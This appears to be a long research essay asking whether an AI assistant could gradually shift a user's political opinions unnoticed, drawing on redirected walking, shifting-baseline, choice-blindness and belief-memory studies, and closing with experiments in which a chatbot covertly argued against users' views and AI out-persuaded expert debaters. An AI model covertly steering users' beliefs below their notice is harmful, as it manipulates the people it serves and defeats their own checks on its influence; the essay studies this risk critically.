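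*Estimation of Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking Techniques* (Steinicke, Bruder and colleagues, 2010) measured how much a person's movement can be distorted before they notice. The 12 participants moved with various distortions and chose between two answers, such as whether the turn they saw was smaller or larger than the one their body made. An earlier version of the test asked for a yes or no, which let unsure people keep saying no.

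"Estimation of Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking Techniques" found that people wearing a virtual reality headset could physically turn about 49% more or 20% less than the headset showed without noticing. When the display showed a right angle, the user might really have turned anywhere from 72 to 134 degrees. The software could also shrink distances by 14% or stretch them by 26% unnoticed, and people walking along a circle with a radius of 22 metres believed they were going straight.

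On that circle, each metre turns the walker by about 2.6 degrees. Suppose someone keeps walking at exactly this limit. After 35 metres they have turned through a right angle, and after 69 they are heading in the opposite direction, which is the largest change of direction possible. After 138 metres they are back where they started, but they have seen themselves walk in a straight line and have not noticed turning at any point.

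The threshold is uncertain. *Rethinking Redirected Walking* contrasts the estimate of 2.6 degrees per metre with 4.9 from a later study by Grechkin and colleagues. The higher figure would allow a circle with a radius of only about 12 metres. Thresholds also vary widely between individuals. Universität Hamburg's *Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking* reports that people are quite good at detecting the manipulation when they concentrate on it and have nothing else to do. The measured limits may therefore understate how much manipulation someone absorbed in a game would miss.

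Staying below the threshold takes enough room or time for many small steps. The same project page says basic redirected walking needs a space of about 45 by 45 metres. *Revisiting Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking* (Grechkin, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) points out that common steering programs have very limited effect in a space the size of a living room. Avoiding a wall three metres away requires a sharper turn than the software can hide. Small steps can add up to a large change, but a manipulator in a hurry has to risk being noticed.

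A typical program tracks where the user is and keeps choosing whichever distortion turns them towards the middle of the room. Some researchers have trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the best score. The score can reward it for keeping users away from walls. The controller then learns to steer people using distortions that its designers have limited to what users are unlikely to notice. This is a harmless example of a system that adapts its actions to a person's behaviour to reach a goal.

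### Reaching with a rotated cursor

Motor learning experiments produce a similar effect with a simpler set-up. A participant moves a cursor to a target on a screen but cannot see their own hand. The experimenter then rotates the cursor's path relative to the hand's. A sudden rotation of 30 degrees sends the cursor visibly off course, and people notice. If the rotation instead grows by half a degree with each reach, each miss is small, and the participant corrects the next movement without much thought. After 60 reaches the hand is moving 30 degrees away from the target, and many participants have not noticed any change.

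When the experimenter switches the rotation off, the participant's next reaches miss in the opposite direction. This after-effect shows that the participant's movements have changed, because someone who was merely putting up with an odd cursor could go back to normal at once.

In both walking and reaching, people respond to errors too small for them to notice, and their responses add up. This helps with a weak point of the argument, which is that a step too small to notice might also be too small to have any effect. People trying to walk straight or hit a target keep correcting themselves against what they see, so the system can change their movements by shifting that reference, without pushing them.

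It is less clear what would play this part in a conversation, because someone reading a slanted answer about rent control is not steering towards a target that the assistant can shift by half a degree. The nearest equivalent might be a person who tries to hold a moderate opinion and judges what is moderate from the range of arguments they meet. If an assistant slowly moved that range, the person might move too, to stay in the middle. This is a guess that the experiments on walking and reaching do not test.

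### Why these changes were easy to hide

Together, the experiments strongly support the first premise for changes in people's surroundings. People can miss a gradual change many times larger than one they would notice in a direct comparison, even when they are searching for a change. But the experimenters had advantages that an AI system talking to someone about politics would lack.

The experimenters controlled everything relevant that the participant could see. The headset shut out the room, and a glimpse of a real wall would have ended the illusion. But a user who asks an AI assistant about rent control also hears from neighbours, newspapers and perhaps a landlord, whose views don't shift along with the assistant's answers.

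The deception also involved mainly one sense. Redirected walking works because vision tends to override the senses of balance and body position when the disagreement between them is small. People notice larger disagreements, which limits the technique. When people form beliefs about policy, no single source of information reliably overrides the rest.

Participants in redirected walking studies had also agreed to take part. People who put on a headset accept that its designers will decide what they see, and they can take it off. Their consent removes most of the ethical objection to the technique. It may also make them less suspicious than they would be of a stranger who tried to turn them around in the street, although someone who knows about redirected walking can watch for it.

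The picture experiments differ from everyday use of an AI assistant most in their timescale. The pictures changed over a period of between 12 seconds and a few minutes, and people watched them in one sitting. Someone who uses an assistant every day for a year sees it in short visits with long breaks between them. These breaks are somewhat like the blank screen between two photographs, which helped people find colour changes. But those people knew that a test was coming and had tried to memorise the first photograph, whereas hardly anyone memorises a chatbot's answers to compare them with later ones.

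## How people lose track of the starting point

The second premise, that an observer loses track of the starting point, concerns much longer periods than laboratory experiments cover. The best evidence comes from people who live or work in places where the fish, birds or weather change over years or decades.

In a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that fishers and marine scientists tend to treat the stocks they found at the start of their careers as the natural state, and judge later losses against that. The next generation starts from whatever is left, so a species can decline enormously over two centuries while each generation sees only a modest loss. *Shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2018) reviews the research that followed.

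### Generational and personal amnesia

Papworth and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, distinguished two forms of the syndrome. In generational amnesia, young people never saw the earlier state and don't learn about it from those who did. In personal amnesia, people saw the earlier state but have forgotten it, and believe things were always much as they are now. The rent-control story depends on personal amnesia, because it follows the same user from January to December. Generational amnesia would apply to people who start using an assistant after its answers have already changed.

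Papworth and colleagues call something a shifting baseline only if a real change has occurred and people's perceptions miss it in the way the theory predicts. Under generational amnesia, younger people should see less change than older people, while under personal amnesia, people should think that present conditions also held in the past. Without independent data on the change, a difference in perception between age groups is ambiguous. If older villagers say that sparrows have declined and younger ones disagree, the younger villagers may lack experience of earlier conditions, or nostalgia may lead the older ones to report a decline that never happened.

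A study of a village in Yorkshire compared residents' memories with 20 years of bird surveys. Younger residents were less aware of how the numbers of common birds had changed, and older residents were better at naming the birds that had been most common in the past. This is fairly good evidence of generational amnesia, though from one village. Many older residents had also kept a reasonably accurate baseline for two decades, which counts against the idea that personal amnesia is universal.

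### Fishers of different ages

Most of the evidence comes from fishing communities. In the upper Gulf of California, where fish stocks had fallen by at least 60% in 50 years, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) asked fishers which sites and species were depleted. Soga and Gaston report that younger fishers named about a quarter as many as older ones. They also report similar age gaps from Indonesia and Tanzania, and among people asked about wildlife in Bolivia and water supplies in Alaska.

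Younger fishers' shorter lists of sites show that they know less about the past, but not what they believe about it. Someone who doesn't name a site may think it was always poor, or may never have fished there. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, a study from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, gives more direct evidence of what fishers believe. Among older fishers who used beach nets, 73% recognised one species of shark as overfished, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. As the large fish disappeared, species that fishers had once ignored or used as bait gradually became their main catch.

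McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured a decline in fish size directly from holiday photographs. Since the 1950s, two Key West companies have taken passengers on day fishing trips and hung the largest fish on a board at the dock. A professional photographer took pictures of the displays from 1956 to 1985, and McClenachan did the same in 2007. The boards had stayed the same height, so she used them as a scale to estimate the length of 1,275 fish, and from that their weight.

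The average trophy fish weighed 19.9 kg in the late 1950s and 2.3 kg in 2007. Sharks shrank from nearly two metres long to under one, but most of the drop in weight came from a change of species. Large groupers made up 66% of the displayed weight in the late 1950s, while nearly three quarters of the trophies in 2007 were small snappers. Bans on catching two species of large grouper explain part of this change, but the decline was still clear when McClenachan excluded the protected species.

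After adjusting for inflation, the advertised price of the trip stayed between $40 and $48 a day throughout, and passenger numbers did not change significantly between 1982 and 2006. McClenachan interprets this as a shifted baseline among anglers. That is plausible, but nobody asked the customers. Many may have been first-time visitors with no earlier trips to compare with, and others may have come for a day at sea and not cared much about the size of the fish.

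Regular customers would also have struggled to see the trend. A steady fall from 19.9 to 2.3 kg over about 50 years would be a little over 4% a year, though the real decline was uneven, with no significant change in size before 1980. An angler comparing one summer with the next would have had to spot that 4% among trophies that, in the early years, ranged from 40-centimetre snappers to two-metre sharks. This variation makes the small yearly changes hard to notice, and variation among an assistant's answers may hide small changes in their slant in the same way.

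Even the photographs begin too late to show an untouched reef. Commercial boats had already reduced shark numbers in the 1930s and 1940s, and had fished for large groupers since at least the 1880s. A researcher who treated the reef of 1956 as its natural state would make the mistake Pauly described.

### What fishers remember of their own catches

Differences between age groups cannot show whether individuals forget. Testing that requires comparing a person's memory with a record of what they experienced. Thurstan, Buckley and colleagues made this comparison for 74 fishers on the coast of Queensland, Australia, in *Setting the Record Straight* (2016). They asked each fisher to recall a good, a typical and a poor day's catch from particular periods up to 50 years earlier. They asked for logbooks only afterwards, so that nobody could look up the answers.

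The fishers remembered good and poor catches rather well. On average, the catch they remembered as good was bigger than 89% of the catches in their own records for that period, and the one they remembered as poor was bigger than 18%. These memories did not get significantly worse with time. They remembered typical catches less accurately. For the past year, their figure was about 11% above the recorded average, a gap that could be due to chance, and the exaggeration grew by 0.65 percentage points for each year further back.

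These fishers remembered past catches as better than they were, which is the opposite of what personal amnesia predicts. Someone who has forgotten how good catches used to be should remember them as being like today's. If catches had not changed in 20 years, a fisher with the average bias would still perceive a decline of about 10%, because they would overstate today's typical catch by 11% and that of 20 years ago by 24%.

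Daw (2010), in *Shifting baselines and memory illusions*, explains how such an error could arise. Most days' catches are ordinary and a few are huge, and fishers tend to remember the huge ones. This bias, which Papworth and colleagues call memory illusion, makes a decline look steeper, while both forms of amnesia make it look shallower. Daw was commenting on a study of seahorse catches in which the longest-serving fisher reported the greatest decline. Younger fishers may have missed the worst of the decline, or the veteran may have been remembering a few exceptional catches. The seahorse researchers' estimates of extinction risk differed greatly depending on what they assumed about such biases.

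Thurstan and colleagues tested memory under favourable conditions. They first took each fisher through the boats and equipment of a whole career, and used those details as prompts. Only 74 of about 250 fishers they interviewed could supply suitable records, and people who keep logbooks may remember better than those who don't. So the study shows that people can retain an old baseline for decades and recall it when prompted in the right way. It provides less evidence about whether they consult that baseline unprompted.

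### What people treat as normal weather

In fisheries a generation takes decades to turn over, but Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found signs of a baseline that moves within a few years. They used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts that contained weather words and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same week of the year.

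The climate had changed by different amounts in different places and seasons, which let Moore and colleagues test whether people's baseline for normal weather moves. They found that unusual temperatures caused less comment in counties that had already had several years of them, as would happen if the baseline moved. If people judged the weather against a fixed, distant past, a week 3 °C colder than in the 1980s would cause the same amount of comment everywhere. In the coldest quarter of the data, unusual cold caused extra comment when it was new, but no longer did after more than five years in a row. Unusual heat in hot, humid places seemed to lose its novelty even faster, although that estimate was less precise.

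From the cold weeks they worked out which past years cancelled the effect of the present one. The resulting baseline is a weighted average:

B = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈

Here T₂ is the temperature in the same week two years ago, T₃ is the temperature three years ago, and so on, and the weights w add up to 1. People therefore appeared to base their sense of normal weather on temperatures from two to eight years ago, with those from two to four years ago counting most.

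Moore and colleagues then asked whether people had stopped commenting because they had adapted. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, using software that scores positive and negative words. Unusual cold and humid heat made these posts more negative, and still did after five to ten years. People had apparently stopped remarking on the weather even though it still bothered them.

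In climate projections with high emissions, temperatures over the 21st century rise far above their 1981–2010 average, but with the moving baseline they stay only slightly above what people would have come to expect. In 26% of years they would be cooler than expected. This projection assumes that a rule estimated from less than three years of posts will hold for the rest of the century, at temperatures that the people in the study never experienced.

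Using posts to measure memory has a more basic weakness. Somebody who has just been through a fifth mild winter may remember the harsh ones well but not post about the weather because it is no longer news. Media organisations wrote less than 5% of the posts, but their reports could have prompted many of the others. The study also covers average temperatures, whereas a flood or a wildfire might stay remarkable for longer.

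Another result suggests that the moving baseline affects what people believe as well as what they talk about. Belief in climate change was related to how warm a county had been compared with that baseline, even after Moore and colleagues controlled for the county's total warming since the 1980s. They treat this as a first look, and other differences between counties could explain the correlation.

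People sometimes track a long trend correctly, so comparison with the recent past cannot fully explain how they judge change. *On people’s perceptions of climate change and its impacts* compared what people in three altitude zones said about winter with local weather records. In the middle zone, where the change was clear and consistent, most people correctly said that winters had become less cold. In the highlands, people tended to think winters were getting colder, which partly contradicted a 37-year warming trend. But that trend was less clear, and very cold days and nights had become more common there, so people may have been responding to those extremes.

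### When the whole record is in view

*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that showing people the full history may not be enough to make up for a lost starting point, because the form of the record matters too. In a series of experiments, the researchers told people about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Some saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two sets of data so that the trends were equally strong, then asked people to rate the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10.

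Among nearly 800 participants, those who saw the lake graph gave ratings 0.40 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). They also thought the temperature had risen more, although they had seen no temperatures. SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* reports the results shown in the table.

| Measure | Lake froze or not | Temperature curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average impact rating, fictional town | 7.5 | 6.6 |
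| Average impact rating, data from five real lakes | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Share who saw a point where the pattern changed | 73% | 56% |

The difference is moderate. As an illustration, if the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

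The last row of the table comes from an experiment with about 400 people that tested a possible explanation. Winters with ice gradually become rarer as the lake warms, but a run of ice-free winters at the end of the graph looks like a sudden change. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the project for a general audience, calls this an "illusion" of sudden shifts. People in the lake group also agreed more closely on when the change had happened. In both groups, those who saw a sudden change rated the impact higher.

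The lake group was not necessarily right, because the town was invented, the question had no correct answer, and the break was not really there. Someone who wanted to exaggerate a small change could use the same kind of graph. The researchers also accept that people's emotional connection to the lake may have contributed to the result, since an ice-free winter means a winter without skating.

These experiments show that people can underrate a gradual change, or at least rate it lower than an equivalent change that seems abrupt, even with the starting point in view. They don't show anyone losing a baseline, because all the participants had 80 years of data in front of them and didn't have to remember anything. Dubey suggests in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home* that a yes-or-no record works because it marks a threshold after which something that used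 to happen no longer does.

Just telling people that a change is abrupt may not make them more concerned about it. In *Tipping points ahead*, 381 people read a description of climate change as linear, a description of it as nonlinear, one that didn't specify, or nothing. Their average risk ratings were almost identical, at 5.64 on a seven-point scale for the linear version and 5.67 for the nonlinear one. The study measured general concern about climate change, which was already high, so a message had less room to raise it. The result still limits how far one can generalise from the lake.

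### How records can preserve a baseline

Soga and Gaston name three causes of shifting baselines in nature: a lack of historical data, less contact with nature, and less knowledge of it. They consider the lack of data fundamental. Most European schemes for monitoring wildlife began late in the 20th century, when human pressure on nature was already more than half its present level. A starting point taken from those schemes therefore describes nature after people had already changed it.

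Experts and officials can lose track of the starting point as easily as the public. People were fishing the Dogger Bank, a shallow area of the North Sea, before the 16th century, and its fish have long been declining. Yet the targets for protecting it rest only on present-day data. People who set standards for AI systems could make the same mistake if they judged each new version only against the last. Soga and Gaston argue that low targets satisfy decision-makers too early, which allows further damage and lowers the next baseline. But they found no quantitative study of how much shifting baselines affect conservation policy, and little evidence on how strong this feedback is.

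To address these causes, they recommend collecting data and reconstructing past conditions, restoring damaged places to show people what an earlier state was like, encouraging people to spend time in nature, and teaching them about its past as well as its present. Baselines can also shift when conditions improve, so a good record would guard against taking improvements for granted.

Some evidence suggests that records influence what people notice. A day that breaks a local heat record may feel no different from one that falls just short, because a record exists only in the data. Hyde and Albarracín (2023), in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, matched record-breaking days in 2022 to survey answers across the United States. People in counties with more record days believed more strongly that excessive heat was getting worse, even after the study controlled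 for average temperature and the number of extremely hot days. The link was stronger among people more sceptical of climate science. Sixteen record days predicted about the same difference in perception as being an average Democrat rather than an independent. The study is correlational, but one natural explanation is that news reports of a broken record compare today with the whole past, which gives people a distant baseline they would not otherwise use.

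Keeping a record doesn't guarantee that people will recognize a change. Soga and Gaston concede that even very good evidence has not always convinced people of a historical trend. Someone also has to have a reason to check the record, and then check it.

A user whose AI assistant saves their conversations has a better record of the starting point than most fishers have of past fish stocks. In December, she can reread the answer the assistant gave about rent control in January. But the saved conversations contain much less about what she thought in January, unless she told the assistant.

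## Whether people notice that their own beliefs have changed

People rarely write down their opinions on issues such as rent control, so they usually have to rely on memory to judge whether those opinions have changed. Psychologists have tested such memories by recording people's opinions, changing those opinions, and then asking people what they used to think.

### Recalling an opinion after it has changed

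Goethals and Reckman (1973), in *The perception of consistency in attitudes*, asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues. One was busing, the policy of taking children to schools further away to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups of four. Three students in each group either all supported busing or all opposed it, and the fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently against their view.

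After hearing the arguments, opponents of busing became much less opposed, and most supporters ended up against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, reminding them that the researchers still had the answers and would check. Students in a control group remembered accurately, but those who had been through the discussion recalled something close to their new opinion. The former supporters remembered having been against busing, and remembered a stronger opposition than the original opponents did. None of them said the discussion had changed their mind. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought.

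Bem and McConnell reported a similar error in 1970. Their students wrote essays against their own views, changed their opinions, and then said they had held the new opinions a week earlier. This result needs more caution because a large group of laboratories has since failed to replicate the essay method's effect on opinions, as Sleegers et al. (2024) discuss in *When replication fails*. However, the failed replication does not test how well people remember what they thought before their opinions changed.

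Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, studied beliefs about whether spanking is effective discipline. They recruited 128 undergraduates who had given one of the three lowest or three highest answers on a nine-point scale. Seven to 11 weeks later, each student read a text of about 1,900 words that presented research supporting one side. The students then gave their current belief and, on a separate sheet, tried to circle the number they had chosen at the start of the semester. A second experiment repeated this with 117 students. In the table, 1 is the most extreme form of a student's original view and 9 is the most extreme form of the opposite view.

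| Text the student read | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Opposing, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Supporting, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Supporting, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read an opposing text moved by almost 1.8 points on average but recalled moving by only about 0.4, so they were aware of about a quarter of the change.

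That fraction makes their memory look slightly worse than it was. Students who read a supporting text also drifted towards the middle and misremembered their original answer by about 0.4 points. Some of this drift probably arose because Wolfe and Williams picked people for their extreme answers, and some of them would have answered less extremely on another day. If the supporting-text group serves as a rough comparison, the opposing texts moved beliefs by an extra 1.4 points and memories of the original belief by an extra 0.9. In this illustrative calculation, the texts shifted people's memories about two thirds as far as their beliefs.

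One explanation, which the psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989, is that people reconstruct an old opinion from their present one. They ask themselves what they think now and whether they are likely to have changed, and they tend to assume their opinions haven't. Another explanation is that what people have just read comes to mind more easily than whatever they based their earlier answer on. Wolfe and Williams could not separate the two, but they found that students who understood or remembered the text better were no better at recalling their original belief.

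Ross's explanation also allows for the opposite error, if people assume that things have changed more than they have. This might be why the Queensland fishers remembered typical catches as larger than they were, although nobody asked them what they had assumed.

For loosely held opinions, these studies support the second premise, that people forget what they used to believe. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as the topic partly because most undergraduates have no children and were unlikely to be committed to a view. Some students may have made up an answer on the spot in the first survey, which would have left them little to remember.

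The evidence for the first premise is indirect, because the researchers changed participants' opinions in a single session rather than in small steps. But people who overlook most of a change made within an hour or so would hardly notice a change one hundredth the size.

### Choice blindness

People can also lose track of a choice within seconds. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People objected at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13%), and counting swaps they mentioned later raised the total to no more than 26%. They did not catch swaps more often when the two faces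 looked less alike. Many explained a choice they had not made, and some of their reasons referred to features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

People may notice a swap without objecting to it at the time. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the task on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, who objected to 17% of the swaps as they happened. By the end, 24 of the 32 had reported the swaps, half of them only when asked on a questionnaire about problems with the task. Seven of the 12 who caught a swap at the time failed to report later ones. Similarly, in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents objected at once and over half reported a swap afterwards. Some late reports may be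 guesses, as Taya and colleagues point out, but the low rates of immediate objection probably exaggerate how often people miss the swaps.

Other experiments altered people's answers to surveys. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a magic trick to reverse people's answers to moral questions on a paper form, and 69% of them missed at least one of two reversals. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) altered voters' answers during a Swedish election campaign, on the issues that divided the two main coalitions. Voters detected no more than 22% of the changes.

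*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments at Lund University, with 140 and 232 people, that tested whether the false answers had a lasting effect. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements from 0 to 100. The tablet secretly moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the midpoint, and the experimenter then went through four answers with them, including those two. Half the participants only read out and confirmed each answer, while the others also explained it. All of them could change an answer that looked wrong. Participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

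People corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest. Across the two experiments combined, accepting an altered answer is estimated to have moved people's next rating about 20 points towards it if they had only confirmed it, and about 30 points if they had also explained it. A week later, about 10 points of the first shift and 20 points of the second remained. The table shows how often people's ratings were then on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answer. The row for all altered answers is calculated from the two rows above it.

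| Type of answer | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 41% | 47% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 8% |
| All altered answers | about 26% | about 27% |
| Never altered | 12% | 17% |

The figures for accepted answers overstate the effect. People mostly accepted changes to opinions they held weakly, and a weak opinion needs only a small change to cross the midpoint. Because the tablet randomly picked which answers to alter, it is fairer to compare all the altered answers with the unaltered ones. By that measure, this one brief deception still moved opinions by about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second after a week.

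Someone who defends a false answer may be mistaken about their own opinion, or the false answer may have changed their opinion without their realising. The later ratings suggest that opinions did change at least some of the time, since people kept giving the new answer when nobody was showing it to them.

The effect does not always last or spread. Johansson et al. (2013) found that people were later more likely to choose faces they had originally rejected, but in Taya and colleagues' study the shift in preferences had disappeared when 25 of the participants rated the faces again about 16 days later.

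*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people in Argentina noticed when their survey answers were altered shortly before the 2015 presidential election. People missed 60% of 131 changes in face-to-face interviews and 55% of 4,848 changes online. The researchers then told participants that their answers matched the candidate they opposed. None of the 56 people interviewed in person switched candidates. Online, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier Swedish work had found that voting intentions did change. Online participants were less confident in the altered answers they had accepted, so they may have sensed something was wrong.

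Detection also depends on whether tampering seems possible. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected only 12% of the changes when a magic trick altered a paper survey, but 41% in a second experiment with a less magical procedure on a computer. This is possibly because people are used to computers malfunctioning but have rarely seen a completed paper form change, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports a similar rate of 40.5% across 264 altered ratings.

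These experiments suggest that a written note is a reliable record of a user's original opinion only if nobody else can edit it. If somebody alters the opinion she wrote down in January, she will probably believe the altered version when she rereads it in December.

### Firm opinions and good reasons to change

People keep better track of the opinions they care about. In the two experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people had rated their confidence at an average of 70 and 77 out of 100 for the answers they later corrected, but only 56 and 58 for those they accepted. Someone who often argues about rent control should also find her view easier to recall, although none of these experiments varied how often people had rehearsed their views. Interest in politics was apparently not enough, since people who described themselves as politically engaged corrected no more answers than others.

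Political opinions can also be very stable when nobody interferes with them. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which people's party affiliation stayed the same for almost four decades. Only a minority of their opinions on individual issues changed, and those changed incrementally and consistently. A person's view on one issue can therefore move slowly in one direction without any AI involved, even if she keeps the same party for most of her life.

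Many unnoticed changes are also reasonable. A student who knows little about the research on spanking can read a summary of it, change her mind for good reasons and forget what she used to believe. But a person who thinks she has always held a view has less reason to ask what persuaded her. Wolfe and Williams chose at random whether each student read a text for or against spanking. The students' poor memory of their earlier beliefs would have made it harder for them to notice and question the text's influence.

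### When the meaning of the scale changes

Asking someone the same question in January and December avoids relying on memory, but it assumes that her answers mean the same thing both times. A change in what people mean by their answers is called response shift. It worries researchers who measure quality of life, because a patient who has been ill for a year may have come to expect less of her health and so rate it as highly as before. People may also change how much weight they give to different parts of a question, or how they understand the thing they are rating.

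Suppose a user wants to limit yearly rent increases to 3%, and in January she rates her support for rent control at 80 out of 100. Over the year she reads about campaigners who want to freeze all rents. In December she still wants the 3% limit, but it now seems moderate to her, so she answers 65. The survey shows a 15-point drop, although her view of the policy has not changed.

The opposite error matters more for gradual manipulation. Suppose that by December she would accept limits on rent only in an emergency, but her assistant has rarely mentioned any stronger policy, so she still thinks of herself as a firm supporter and answers 80 again. The survey records no change, because the same influence changed both her opinion and her idea of what counts as strong support.

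Concrete questions reduce this problem. A question about the largest rent increase a landlord should be allowed to charge would have revealed the second change and correctly shown no change in the first case. But even the same percentage can mean different things at different times, since a 3% limit is generous to landlords when prices are stable and strict when they are rising by 10% a year. Some researchers try to correct for response shift by asking people to rate their earlier state again by their present standards, but that brings back the problem of biased memory.

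Response shift probably explains little of the memory error that Wolfe and Williams found, because they asked students to circle the same number as before, not to rate their old belief again.

### What two measurements of one person can show

Even when a scale keeps its meaning, a person's answers vary from day to day with mood, attention and how carefully she reads the question. Clinical psychologists have the same difficulty in deciding whether a patient has improved, and they often use the reliable change index:

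RCI = (x₂ − x₁) / (√2 × SEM)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the person's two scores, and SEM is the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the random error in one score. The √2 is there because both scores contain error. If errors follow a normal distribution, someone who has not changed will get an index above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time. The smallest change that counts as reliable is therefore

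1.96 × √2 × SEM

The standard error of measurement depends on how widely scores vary between people and on the reliability of the scale, which is the share of that variation that reflects real differences and not random error:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

For example, if an opinion scale from 0 to 100 has a standard deviation of 25 and a reliability of 0.8, the standard error of measurement is 25 × √0.2, or about 11.2 points. The smallest reliable change is then 1.96 × 1.41 × 11.2, or about 31 points. If a user's support for rent control falls from 80 to 50, a researcher with only these two measurements cannot distinguish the fall from noise.

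The test can also miss real changes somewhat larger than 31 points. Random error is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it, so a person whose opinion has moved by 31 points will show a measured change above that threshold only about half the time. Someone who has moved by 10 points will do so about 9% of the time. At the 0.1 points a day in the earlier illustration, a user would take 310 days to move 31 points if nothing faded. With the daily fading, the total change would be 1 point, which two measurements would almost never reveal. The shift of 0.034 standard deviations that Kalla found after eight weeks of slanted AI answers would be less than 1 point on this scale.

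Better measurement lowers the smallest reliable change, to about 15 points at a reliability of 0.95. Averaging ten separate measurements in January and ten in December would lower it from the original 31 points to about 10, if their errors are independent. People who remember yesterday's answer may repeat it, and the extra measurements would then add less information than independent ones.

Individuals' answers vary over time even when nobody tampers with them. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, 12% of the untouched answers in the first experiment and 17% in the second were on the opposite side of the midpoint a week later, though some had probably started close to it. The average untouched answer in the first experiment had moved by only about 2 points. The 31-point limit does not apply to averages over many people, because individual errors largely cancel out, but averages cannot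 show which people have changed.

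## Whether small influences from AI add up

People remember their old opinions poorly, so they can easily miss a large shift in their views. But small pushes produce a large shift only if the third premise also holds, which is that the pushes add up. Researchers have recently tested parts of that premise on AI systems.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla ran the closest test so far, a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Two other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

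| Influence | Shift in attitudes | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

Eight weeks of covert argument had less than a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, though the true covert effect could be zero or several times larger than measured. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce this to about ±0.05 if those answers had a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones. With either margin, the covert effect is still far smaller than the open one.

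The average doesn't show why the covert chatbot had so little effect. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between two steps in persuasion: people have to receive a message, and then they have to accept it. If only one user in ten ever mentioned the policy, and each of those users moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average over the whole group would be 0.034. It would be the same if everyone discussed the policy every week and moved by only 0.034. In the second case covert argument hardly works, but in the first it works well when the policy comes up, so it could be powerful on a topic that users raise every day.

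Kalla concludes that survey experiments assigning people to openly persuasive conversations with chatbots probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into such conversations.

### Why open conversations are so much stronger

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's contest between AI and expert human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic.

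| Persuader | Average shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only under a limit on how much it could write. Without the limit, the AI produced 294 words almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the larger number of facts the AI can fit into a conversation.

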